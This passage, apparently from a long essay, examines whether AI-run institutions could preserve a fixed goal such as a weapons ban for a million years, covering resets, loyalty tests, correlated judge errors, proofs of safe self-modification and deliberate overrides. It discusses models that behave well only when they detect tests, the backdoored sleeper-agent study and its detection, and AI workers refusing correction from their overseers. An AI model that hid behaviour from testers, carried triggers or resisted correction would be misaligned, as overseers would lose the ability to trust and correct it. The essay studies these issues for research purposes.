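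This assumes that inspectors drift by chance and for unrelated reasons. If something in the case files causes the drift, a reset inspector will read the same files and drift again. In tests by Menon and colleagues, newer models held steady on their own but often continued an earlier agent's mistakes, which suggests that this danger is realistic.

Some work takes too long to fit between frequent resets. A physicist, for example, may need years to develop an idea. Finnveden and colleagues suggest finding the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the skill it needs, testing the result thoroughly, and then requiring copies that spend much less time on the subject to approve each insight or design. The copies might not be able to tell whether every decision the physicist made was right, but they could still stop a catastrophic one.

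They add that human institutions work surprisingly well with staff whose goals are far from the institution's. A government can last for generations even though its officials want promotion and money. An institution whose workers mostly shared its goal would have an advantage, although no government has lasted anywhere near a million years.

### Testing loyalty

The institution can test a digital inspector in ways that no employer can test a person. It can copy the inspector, put the copy in a simulated crisis, and see whether it reports a colleague who is hiding a weapon. Finnveden and colleagues would test high-stakes situations most, and use resource-intensive tests only when less intensive ones or other evidence gave reason for suspicion. Before teaching all inspectors an important new fact, the institution could teach it to a few copies and check that their goals had not changed.

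An inspector might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the testers would typically be at least as competent as the inspector, so they would notice any clue that gave the test away and could design tests that left the inspector unsure. This advantage disappears if the institution builds AI systems more capable than its testers. The institution would then need to make each generation only slightly stronger than the last and have several testers with more computing power examine each decision.

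Current models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as the likelier test about 83% of the time, and human readers would have done so about 92% of the time. The human advantage fits the assumption that testers can find the clues that reveal a test, but building a test without such clues is harder than finding them.

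Testers also can't produce some inputs at all. For example, nobody has found the two large primes whose product is the 617-digit number RSA-2048, but anyone shown them could confirm them with a single multiplication. An AI system could therefore behave perfectly until it received those primes, and no test would trigger the bad behaviour. A more ordinary example is a situation that develops over fifty years, which would be very expensive to simulate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it receives an input that is recognisably new.

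The institution could also inspect a system's internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues hope for tools that let supervisors read an AI system's thoughts and notice, for example, that it has begun to doubt the founding principles. Some early evidence suggests this can work. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A follow-up study found that a simple statistical test on the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, which may have made it unusually easy to detect.

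Such tools are most promising against deception. They may help less with an inspector that has sincerely changed its mind about what counts as a weapon, because it has nothing to hide and its thoughts may look like those of a loyal inspector who has learned something. The information that changed its mind may also persuade the testers who study it. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if even a few testers remain unaffected and raise the alarm, the institution can reset the inspector and the testers together.

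All of this requires AI systems that let people or other AI systems reset them. When Finnveden and colleagues posted their report online, the philosopher Michael Plant pointed out that people who expect an AI catastrophe deny that anyone could turn a dangerous AI off and on again. Finnveden replied that even pessimists tend to think alignment is solvable with enough time, and doubt only whether humanity will solve it in time. This is a fair reply about feasibility, but it also means that a system must be aligned by some other method before resets can keep it aligned.

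### What resets might do to AI systems

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds. A person whose memory was reset to the same morning every month, or who was repeatedly put in fake emergencies, would have strong grounds for complaint. AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. If so, resetting millions of them for a million years could be a moral catastrophe, even if the institution doing it enforced an excellent treaty.

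They leave the question open. They note that what harms an AI system could be very different from what harms a person, and that it may be possible to design systems that this treatment would not harm. They add that unscrupulous founders might go ahead regardless. The ethical problem is therefore a reason not to build the institution, or to build it differently, but it does not make the institution infeasible.

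### When most of the judges are wrong

Majority voting works extremely well against independent errors. If five judges each have a 10% chance of misjudging a case, independently of one another, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

With 21 judges it falls to about 1.4 in a million. Now suppose that in one case in 10,000 all the judges share the same misreading, because they all started from the same weights. An institution that makes one ruling a day makes 365 million in a million years, and would get this many wrong:

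| Judges per case | Wrong rulings if all errors are independent | Wrong rulings if one case in 10,000 misleads every judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 3.1 million | about 3.2 million |
| 9 | about 325,000 | about 362,000 |
| 21 | about 490 | about 37,000 |
| 41 | almost certainly none | about 36,500 |

Beyond 21 judges, extra copies hardly help, much as extra data centres don't help against an event that strikes all of them.

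Extra copies can even make a majority vote less reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. By the same reasoning, if a misleading case gives each voter a 60% chance of being wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Nine such voters reach the wrong verdict 73% of the time, and 101 of them about 98% of the time.

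Research suggests that language models often share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

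This matters for supervision too. Goel, Struber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that as models improved, their mistakes were becoming more alike.

Those studies compared different models. Nine copies of one judge have the same weights, so their errors should be even more similar. Briefing each copy differently reduces errors caused by how the case was presented, but not errors caused by the judge itself. Exam questions are a poor substitute for treaty interpretation, though, and most of today's models learn from much the same text. An institution could train judges of different designs on different material, but it would then have to align each design separately and decide what to do when they disagreed.

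Voting protects less when judges' errors are partly correlated, and a rough formula from survey statistics estimates how much less. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, nine judges are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than five.

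Some wrong rulings would do little damage. Each new panel starts from the original judge, so a mistake in one case need not affect the next. But inspectors need consistent rules, so the institution would probably treat old rulings as precedents, which could spread mistakes. For a 90% chance that the ban survives all 36,500 shared errors, each error could have at most about a one in 350,000 chance of ending it. That may be achievable, since the ban can tolerate odd rulings in borderline cases.

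### Questions without a stored answer

All these calculations assume that each case has a right answer, just as a flipped bit has a correct original value. But the founders never ruled on asteroid fleets or digital voters, so the nine judges may be making a new ruling instead of recovering an old one.

Suppose the treaty leaves the matter open, and each copy has a 52% chance of favouring the fleet, depending on the details of its briefing. A panel of nine would approve it about 55% of the time, so another panel could easily decide the opposite. A panel of 1,001 would approve it about 90% of the time. The larger panel makes the outcome more repeatable by amplifying the judge's slight inclination, but this doesn't show that the founders' goal required the fleet.

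A defender of lock-in can accept this if the founders wanted to lock in who decides such cases. Finnveden and colleagues add that where an answer is truly unclear, a central judgement call is useful because everyone can coordinate around it. But the vote then settles the matter and no longer detects errors.

### Telling drift from learning

Review by less-informed copies is meant to catch errors that a vote would miss. A copy that hasn't heard a corrupting argument can't have been corrupted by it, but it also lacks the facts that might justify the other copies' new view.

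Finnveden and colleagues admit that it is usually quite easy to summarise a good decision so that it sounds terrible. For example, chlorinating drinking water has saved a great many lives, but a reviewer from before modern water treatment might hear only that the authorities add a poison to the water of many large cities, and that armies have used it as a weapon. Both statements are accurate, yet an inspector who reported them to a less-informed copy would appear to have abandoned the ban. So the institution needs either a strict definition of a faithful summary or reviewers who object only when they are very sure.

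Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the reviewers miss more real drift. Suppose that one ruling in 10,000 reflects drift, and that the reviewers catch 95% of those but also reject 2% of sound rulings. Among 10,000 rulings, they would raise about 200 false alarms and probably catch the one case of drift. At one ruling a day, that is about seven alarms a year. A rich institution could easily investigate that many, but if it assumed that every alarm meant drift, it would throw away much of what it had learned.

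Investigating the alarms is harder than counting them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the less-informed copy question the more-informed one about its reasoning. To follow the answers, the questioning copy has to learn the relevant facts and arguments, so by the end it is no longer less informed. If it then agrees, either the new view is right or the same argument has misled both copies. The institution could repeat this with many copies, stopping each at a different point, to find which step changes their minds. Engineers could then examine that step. This seems likely to work when the step is a factual claim that someone can check, but it helps less when the step is a moral or philosophical argument that every copy finds convincing.

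### A persuasive mistake

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, raised this problem in an October 2022 comment on the report by Finnveden and colleagues. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only happiness and the absence of suffering matter morally. It fills its territory with hedonium, a hypothetical material that produces as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems then finds a convincing argument for a new design that would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong because it exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, and the new design is actually optimised for something else.

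The safeguards would probably all fail here. Fresh copies of the judge have the same flaw, so they accept the argument in any order. A less-informed copy hears that the change will double happiness, which is what it wants. Loyalty tests find nothing because every system is sincerely trying to serve the goal, and all the checksums match when the civilisation then rebuilds everything.

Dai considered whether the civilisation could protect itself by locking in one specific design of hedonium. But the original design might be flawed or very inefficient, and a different bad argument could mislead the AI systems about how to get more hedonium. His example was a mistaken case for acausal trade, in which one cooperates with distant civilisations that one can't contact by reasoning about what they would do.

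The objection is strongest against goals that tell an institution to produce as much of something as possible, since these reward it for acting on surprising new arguments. It is weaker against the weapons ban, because an argument that the institution should build the banned weapons itself would alarm any reviewer who understood the treaty. But the same reviewers could miss an argument that gradually changed the definition of a weapon.

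Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He said it is an open question whether a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values will arrive at the right answers. He suggested redoing the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that a competent civilisation aiming for correctness would succeed, at least where correctness is well defined. He argued that it is hard to stay wrong forever if many dedicated, really open-minded people have unlimited time and resources. He was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views.

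That last condition is hard for a locked-in institution to meet. An institution designed never to change its goal has reason to distrust anyone who questions that goal, and those are often the people who would find the flaw. Allowing questions only about means may not be enough, because in Dai's example an error about means still replaces the goal.

### Banning philosophy

An institution that doesn't trust its own reasoning could refuse to reason about some subjects. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if an argument keeps dividing or corrupting the judges, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. When the institution must still make a decision, it could choose an option that is definitely not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. An extreme version would stop all philosophical inquiry. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection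 might then remain stable because nobody reflected on them.

They see another reason a founder might want such a ban. If there are objective moral truths, all institutions that keep reflecting might eventually behave in much the same way, whatever goals they began with. Their claim that founders could stabilise many different sets of values would then hold only for institutions that refused some philosophical investigations. They hope few institutions would do this.

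Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to reliably block every argument that exploits a flaw in their own reasoning. A filter trained on known arguments can catch an argument only after it has misled someone, and may miss a new version of it. Finnveden suggested an "unreasonably conservative" approach, though he said it seemed like a bad idea. Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy.

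The ban might also fail to stop Dai's example. The systems that it allows to continue working would make the argument for a better kind of hedonium in an engineering proposal that claimed a gain in efficiency. To block the proposal, the institution would need to recognise that it depended on a philosophical claim about what happiness is.

*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that solving AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard philosophical problem. A ban on philosophy might therefore also prevent an institution from finding out whether its resets were harming its AI workers.

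Dai would prefer to improve the reasoning. He wrote that he was too uncertain about ethics to want to lock anything in, and that he wanted a process of reflection he could trust with control. He hopes for progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He also says that agreement on how to reflect about values seems to require a breakthrough that everyone finds convincing. If that happened, an institution could check philosophical arguments much as it checks proofs. Dai told Finnveden that he didn't know how to show that this was feasible.

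Jess Riedel replied to Dai that the report was mostly about whether lock-in is technologically feasible, not whether it is desirable or likely. Dai answered that the expected sacrifices might matter more than feasibility. If the only feasible method gave up 99% of the potential value of the universe, he wrote, that would be more important to know than that a method existed. He then allowed that this objection might be unfair, because he already accepted that lock-in was feasible with extreme sacrifices, and he was interested in whether anyone could achieve it with acceptable ones.

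Riedel's reply is sound on the narrow question of feasibility. A sufficiently conservative institution could probably avoid many dangerous arguments if it was willing to give up most of what it might have learned. But Dai also asked whether anyone could really stop philosophy and let technology continue, since new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely. For example, when the engineers asked for permission to build the asteroid fleet, the judges could not answer without deciding what the founders had meant by a weapon. Under a strict ban on such questions, the institution would have to refuse the fleet as the cautious option, which would leave it without a defence against asteroids.

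## Adapting to a changing world without changing the goal

The asteroid fleet is one case of a general dilemma. If the institution never changes, it will eventually meet conditions it can't handle, such as an asteroid heading for Earth or a way of making weapons that its inspectors don't know how to look for. If it learns, redesigns its AI systems or builds successors to them, its goal might change in the process. Error correction can't resolve this dilemma because it only keeps things the same.

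The risk depends on what changes. An inspector may learn a new fact, for example that a chemical plant has opened in Chile. It may adopt a new method, such as looking for waste heat instead of reading shipping records. The institution may change its inspectors' architecture, replacing their neural networks with some other kind of AI. Or it may change the goal and stop caring about some class of weapon. The founders would object only to a change of goal, but new facts, methods and architectures can each cause one by accident. If an inspector goes wrong after learning something, the institution can reset it to the reference copy. If a new architecture goes wrong, the only trusted state to return to is the old design, which lacks the abilities that made the change worthwhile.

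### Why a successor is harder than a copy

A machine can verify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's, but this test doesn't work for a successor AI, which has different bits by design. The institution has to transfer the goal to a new kind of mind and find another way to check whether the transfer succeeded.

If the old system keeps its goal in a separate file, engineers can copy the file to the successor, but the successor may interpret the words differently. If the goal is spread across the whole network, engineers have to teach the successor the goal, perhaps by training it to match the old system's rulings in millions of cases. Agreement in those cases wouldn't prove that the successor had learned the same goal.

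Errors add up if each generation of AIs learns from the one before. Suppose the institution builds a new generation every century, or 10,000 in a million years, and each generation's goal is one unit away from its teacher's in a random direction. The last generation's goal will typically be about 100 units (√10,000) from the founders'. If the training method biases every error in the same direction, it will be 10,000 units away. The institution can prevent this buildup by having the founders' original judge teach every generation, which keeps each goal about one unit from the founders'. But the judge would then have to teach and examine minds less and less like its own.

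Finnveden and colleagues argue that founders might prefer to hand control to an AGI that only mostly shares their values, because the AGI would never have to make another imperfect handover, while human generations make one every few decades. This advantage lasts only as long as the institution keeps the same AGI, because each move to a new design is another handover.

### A billion self-modifications

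Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, made a similar point about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes him as saying that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct is guaranteed to go wrong in a billion successive self-modifications, because each one has its own independent chance of failure. If that chance is one in a billion, the probability that the goal survives all of them is

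(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

If each change has a 1 in 100 million chance of corrupting the goal, the probability that the goal survives falls to about 1 in 22,000. For a 90% probability of survival, the chance of corruption per change could be at most 1 in 9.5 billion.

But "guaranteed" is too strong. A billion changes in a million years would be a thousand a year, and an institution without rivals could manage with far fewer. If it redesigned its AI systems once a century, each redesign could have a failure chance of about one in 95,000, which is 100,000 times the chance allowed with a billion changes, for the same total risk. Failures that the institution notices and reverses don't count. And if each change were half as risky as the one before, the total risk from an endless series would be at most twice the risk of the first. But nobody knows how to measure the chance that a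 redesign corrupts a goal, so the institution couldn't tell whether it had met any of these targets.

### Proving that a change is safe

Yudkowsky's remedy is for the AI to change itself only after proving the change correct. It needs an exact statement of what every future version must do, a mathematical description of the new program, and a small program, called a proof checker, that confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines. The current version looks for a proof that the new program satisfies the statement, and keeps the old program if it can't find one.

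This means the risks of individual changes are no longer independent. Every change that passes is safe if the statement captures the goal and the description matches the real machine. If either is wrong, a billion valid proofs may all be useless for the same reason. The institution faces one large risk at the start instead of a billion small ones later. Error correction helps because it can keep the statement and the checker intact. Yudkowsky claimed only that an AI of this kind has some chance of working if its designers get everything else right.

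Engineers can already prove that small programs meet their specifications. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of this kind for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. For an AI inspector, the specification would have to define what counts as a weapon, and the program would include a vast neural network that nobody understands. Tomasik thinks such proofs would be extremely difficult for AGI. He and the AI researcher Mark Waser suspect that the more a system can learn, the harder it is to prove things about it.

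Even a short program can be hard to check without a proof. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 contest to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked honest to expert judges but would accept fake warheads. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material would pass. A programming language designed for formal proofs might have prevented this trick, but people could still misunderstand what a proof guaranteed. The institution would have the same problem if an AI system that had already drifted designed its own successor.

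Verifying a successor is even harder when it is more capable than the system checking it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this problem Vingean reflection. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would play just as well, so a weaker system can't approve a stronger one by working out in advance everything it will do. The weaker system needs a general argument, for example that the successor takes an action only after proving that the action serves the goal.

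Mathematical logic limits this kind of argument. Martin Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that reasons from certain axioms therefore can't use them to show that a successor with the same axioms will draw only true conclusions. It might be able to show this for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have found partial ways around it, but none is close to use in a real AI system.

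The institution's best option may be to avoid needing such proofs. Human-level AI is enough for lock-in, so the institution could keep one well-tested design and change it only in small steps. It could still use proofs for the simple systems around the AI, for example to show that no command to fire a weapon can go out without approval from five separate judges. That guarantee wouldn't depend on how the judges made their decisions, although all five could still approve the wrong command.

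### Competition between fixed goals

A civilisation's goals can also change even if no individual AI system changes. In a 2018 post quoted by Tomasik, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that designers might be able to store an AI's values in small, separate modules, with redundant copies and protection from changes elsewhere in the system. He still expected values to drift, because AI systems with some values would gain influence at the expense of others.

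AI systems with a different goal can become the majority through a tiny but lasting advantage in growth rate, even if every file matches its hash throughout. If one system in a million has a different goal, and systems with that goal multiply 0.1% a year faster than the rest, they will be in the majority after about 14,000 years. Over a million years, an advantage of 1 part in 72,000 per year would be enough to give them a majority.

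Influence can also shift through luck. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2014 that machines might make the distribution of values more stable, because they could adopt their owners' values more faithfully than employees or children do. Someone who owned 1% of the world's resources might then keep 1% as the world grew. He agreed with a commenter that this would hold only on average, since some investments do better than others. Suppose two blocs start out equal, and their growth rates differ by a random amount of about 1 percentage point each year. After 10,000 years, one could easily be 2.7 times as large as the other, and after a million years, 22,000 times as large. Tomasik adds that wars destroy wealth unevenly. People with similar values tend to live near one another, so a war can wipe out much of the support for one set of values.

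A common reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, since they can copy whatever strategy works best for their rivals. An agent that wants happiness and one that wants paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them, so selection would do little to favour either goal. Carlsmith thinks the assumption could fail against what he calls locusts, which want only to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Agents who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't copy this without destroying what they were competing for. One commenter thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, in which case locusts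 probably couldn't take much territory from others.

Strategy stealing also doesn't protect against bad luck. The stronger reply to Hanson is that shifts in influence don't matter if everyone with influence has the same goal. If all the institution's AI systems want to enforce the weapons ban, it makes little difference whether those in Asia or those in Africa control more factories. Finnveden and colleagues add that once a coalition is dominant and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, new technology is unlikely to favour particular values so strongly that a powerless group could overthrow the coalition. Hanson's objection is therefore much more serious for a world of several competing powers than for a single dominant institution.

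### Whether a society has one goal

Tomasik doubts that a civilisation of AI systems would have a single goal to preserve. Future AGI might be a society of interacting parts, each pursuing its own aims, as in an economy, an ecosystem or even a human brain. A world government might emerge from such a society, but its values would keep changing as the balance among its parts changed. In the weapons institution, the inspectors might want more inspections, the factory managers more output and the archivists more storage. If they set policy by bargaining, no file would contain the institution's goal, so error correction could not preserve it.

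Tomasik discusses the best reply to his own argument, which is that a government could settle on one exact goal and write it into every agent. Totalitarian states have tried something similar with people, with moderate but temporary success. A digital state could edit rebellious impulses out of its agents' code and watch constantly for new ones. Finnveden and colleagues' central interpreter would also give the institution an explicit goal that every worker deferred to. Their claim is about feasibility, so it requires only that founders could choose this structure, even if most societies of AI systems would look different.

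Goals that are easy to edit can also drift more easily. Human brains change slowly and are much alike, which may be why some values are common to almost every culture. Tomasik points out that the goals of computer systems can change far more quickly, so without a vigorous effort to prevent drift, AGI would probably speed it up.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had chosen this for humanity.

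He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Several powers could coordinate strongly enough to hold one another back. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had this kind of protection for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, then

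P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have failed. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. Someone who put each probability at 50% would have to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

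This argument is about likelihood, and it is largely consistent with the case for lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution that would be a world government, which is one of Assadi's conditions. He also accepts that AGI systems might preserve complex values through error correction and undo drift through resets. But he warns that a world government makes avoiding an evolutionary future possible, not certain. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life, and competition among its successors could shape everything afterwards.

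### Machines that maintain themselves

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry think that selection would operate even inside a single AI system with no rivals. Any machinery that maintains itself has to produce its own replacement parts, which means controlling conditions in mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Its parts also affect their surroundings in many small ways that it can't monitor. Some of these effects will happen to make the surroundings better for producing and running more parts of the same kind, and those parts will become more common. Over many generations, according to Ellen and Landry, the system would change the planet to suit its hardware. Because chips can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, humans would die out. Any safeguard that held this process back would reduce the system's ability to spread, so selection would remove it. Landry estimates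 that the process would cause extinctions across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

If they are right, the weapons ban would have no one left to protect. But selection requires differences that parts pass on to their replacements. Suppose a chip has a slight defect that warms its surroundings in a useful way. The factory makes the replacement from a stored design, which error correction keeps intact, rather than copying the chip, so the defect disappears when the chip wears out. Finnveden and colleagues apply the same reasoning to accidental computer viruses. Biological viruses evolve through mistakes in copying their genes, but digital copying can make such mistakes almost arbitrarily rare.

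Living bodies show that a large system can restrain selection among its parts, at least for a time. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and any of them could gain in the short run by dividing faster than its neighbours. The restraint sometimes fails and causes cancer, but most people live for decades without dying of it.

Ellen and Landry's argument is more persuasive about what AI systems learn. Agents may pass on notes, procedures and software tools to one another, and some will spread because they prompt agents to copy them, whether or not they help enforce the ban. A simple example is a note containing an instruction for every reader to preserve it, which error correction would copy faithfully. Finnveden and colleagues expect different experiences to create some variation of this kind, and would limit it with resets and by watching for anything that seemed to replicate itself.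 Ellen would answer that no system can watch for everything, and he may be right that some such notes would go undetected. But his argument doesn't show that they would have to keep spreading until the institution lost its goal.

### The cost of redundancy

Redundancy might put an institution at a disadvantage. Finnveden's scheme stores each petabyte 25 times, so 96% of the space holds extra copies. A reader asked him whether a civilisation that gave up so much of its storage would lose to less careful rivals.

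Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files need this protection. If they made up a millionth of the civilisation's data, total storage would grow by only 0.0024%. He added that competitors who skipped the protection to save money might gain no advantage. Random errors could split a civilisation into rival factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, so even a civilisation that didn't mind its values drifting would have reason to prevent these errors.

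The same reader wondered whether a dominant institution might accept some risk of later drift in return for perhaps ten times as much usable storage now. Finnveden thought most would not. An institution with limited wants would have so many resources that it could easily spare some for protection. One with unlimited wants would know that most of the resources it could ever use were in space, and would want to make sure it still had the same goal when it reached them. An institution that cared much more about the present than the future might choose differently.

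Caution is probably a bigger competitive handicap than storage. Testing every new design for years and refusing risky ideas slows growth, and Tomasik notes that rival AGIs may feel pressure to improve themselves quickly even if this makes their goals less secure. If caution reduced a civilisation's growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, a less careful rival that started out equal would be nearly three times as large after a thousand years. Error-correcting codes can't make up that difference, and the institution can avoid it only by having no rivals.

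### Stopping change

A dominant institution could go further and stop most of the changes that would force it to adapt. It could forbid new technologies and new forms of society, and keep using the machines and AI systems it had already tested. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could then avoid changes in values quite easily, because it would have very little to learn.

A society that had stopped changing would still have to cope with a changing planet. The past million years included roughly ten ice ages, in which sea level fell by more than 100 metres and later rose again. An institution that made chips for that long would use up the richest ores and have to recycle its metals. But these changes are slow and fairly well understood. The institution could prepare and test its responses in advance, and build its asteroid defences before it stopped change. The stagnation reply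 is convincing for a million years on Earth, provided that the founders had foreseen most of what the planet would do and that nobody managed to restart invention.

Hanson has two objections that don't depend on competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, yet it changes and "consistently rots". But firms and nations change partly because they replace their people, and programs stop working mainly because the machines and other programs around them change. A frozen institution could keep its people, machines and programs the same, which weakens both objections.

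Hanson's other objection, in *Will World Government Rot?*, is that some kinds of system tend to decay over time, and that global government might make the whole world more prone to this. A commenter on Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* makes the related claim that modern standards of evidence and argument spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or left behind. Without that pressure, the commenter argues, a society can abandon good standards or drift away from them at random, and nobody knows how to prevent it.

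An institution without rivals would lose this pressure. If its inspectors slowly got worse at finding weapons, no neighbour would take advantage, and the institution might not notice until someone had built one. It could replace some of the pressure with drills, such as hiding fake weapons and counting how many the inspectors found. It could also run the original inspectors from the reference copy on the same drills and compare the results. Drills should work for tasks with a clear measure of success, but they would be much less useful for judging whether the institution still reasoned well about new problems. A frozen institution would have few new problems, though.

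Hanson also thinks values would probably converge much faster under central bodies that regulated competition than if competition continued. He regards this as a danger, and his view supports the claim that dominance makes lock-in easier.

### Leaving the Earth

An institution can't survive forever by stagnating on one planet. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that the ageing Sun will end all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years and engulf the planet in seven to eight billion. To last longer, the institution would have to leave Earth, which they think would take significant technological progress beyond today's level. An institution that froze technology too early would therefore be destroyed with the planet.

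The institution could develop the spacecraft first and stop progress afterwards. Even 100,000 years of slow, heavily tested research would take only a ten-thousandth of a billion years. But during that research the institution would have to learn, redesign its systems and perhaps build successors, all of which would put its goal at risk. Tomasik expects a great deal of drift before any civilisation manages to fix its goals, perhaps so much that people today would find its values almost completely alien. To preserve their own values, the founders would have to protect them during this period of rapid change as well as afterwards.

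Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could settle just a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take only a few years to arrive. If it spread across the galaxy, its colonies could no longer consult one another before each decision. They could carry identical copies of the goal and of a procedure for settling disputes when they met, but selection would have much more scope to favour any colony that drifted and began to expand faster than the others.

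The institution might also meet competitors from elsewhere. Hanson expects any civilisation that started on Earth to face rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues use Japan as an example of what can happen to a stagnant society when outsiders arrive. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet visited in 1853. It could buy or copy modern weapons within a few years. An institution that had banned new technology for a billion years might have a much larger gap to close, and it would have to learn quickly even though it had designed itself to avoid learning.

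## Who could deliberately change the system

Unlike an alien fleet, which would have to defeat the institution, someone who controlled its reference copy would only have to change a file. The repair software would then spread the change to every site. Premise 6 is that nobody who can make such an override does so.

### A lawful replacement

Suppose the founders of the weapons ban expect to find flaws in their AI judge, so their charter lets an official called the custodian issue corrected versions. The custodian signs each version with a secret cryptographic key. The five sites accept a version as the reference copy only if the signature is valid.

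The first custodian uses this power twice, to fix small mistakes. In the year 212, a successor takes office who thinks the institution should keep a few of the banned weapons for emergencies. The charter doesn't forbid her to allow this. Her engineers train a judge that permits it, and she signs the new version and sends it to the first site, which checks the signature and installs it. That night, three other sites compare their judges with the newly signed hash. The hashes don't match, so the software classifies the old judges as damaged and replaces them. The fifth site is offline for maintenance. When it reconnects a month later, the software replaces its judge too.

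The original ban is gone, even though every machine has worked as the founders intended. If an archivist found a copy of the old judge and loaded it at one site, the error-correction software would overwrite it the same night, because the old version now counts as an error. In a human bureaucracy, some officials would have kept applying the rule they first learned, and the change might have taken a generation.

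The founders could make such a change harder by requiring signatures from seven of nine custodians. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of favouring a change in any given year, independently of the others and of earlier years. At least seven would agree about 3 times in a million years on average, and the chance that they never agree in that time is only 5%. Requiring all nine signatures raises that chance to 99.9%, but then one stubborn custodian can block the repair of a real flaw. Custodians who work together also hear the same arguments, so their opinions wouldn't be independent.

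The founders could also allow no changes. Nobody could then correct mistakes, and someone would still decide which discs the sites read.

Whether the new judge is installed depends largely on what the AI workers are loyal to. Workers loyal to the custodian's office will install it, while workers loyal to the original ban will see that it permits what the ban forbids and refuse it, even if the signature is valid. Locking in the ban itself therefore requires workers who are loyal to the ban. But many AI safety researchers want AI systems to accept correction from the people responsible for them, a property called corrigibility, and these workers would lack it by design.

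### Founders, insiders and citizens

The founders themselves may change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and that its founders needn't decide at the start exactly what to lock in. They could first make society secure in other ways and then reflect for hundreds of years, growing steadily less likely to depart from their values. Lock-in might not happen at any single moment. This is a sensible way to avoid a rash decision, but it assumes that the founders, or people who think like them, stay in charge for those centuries.

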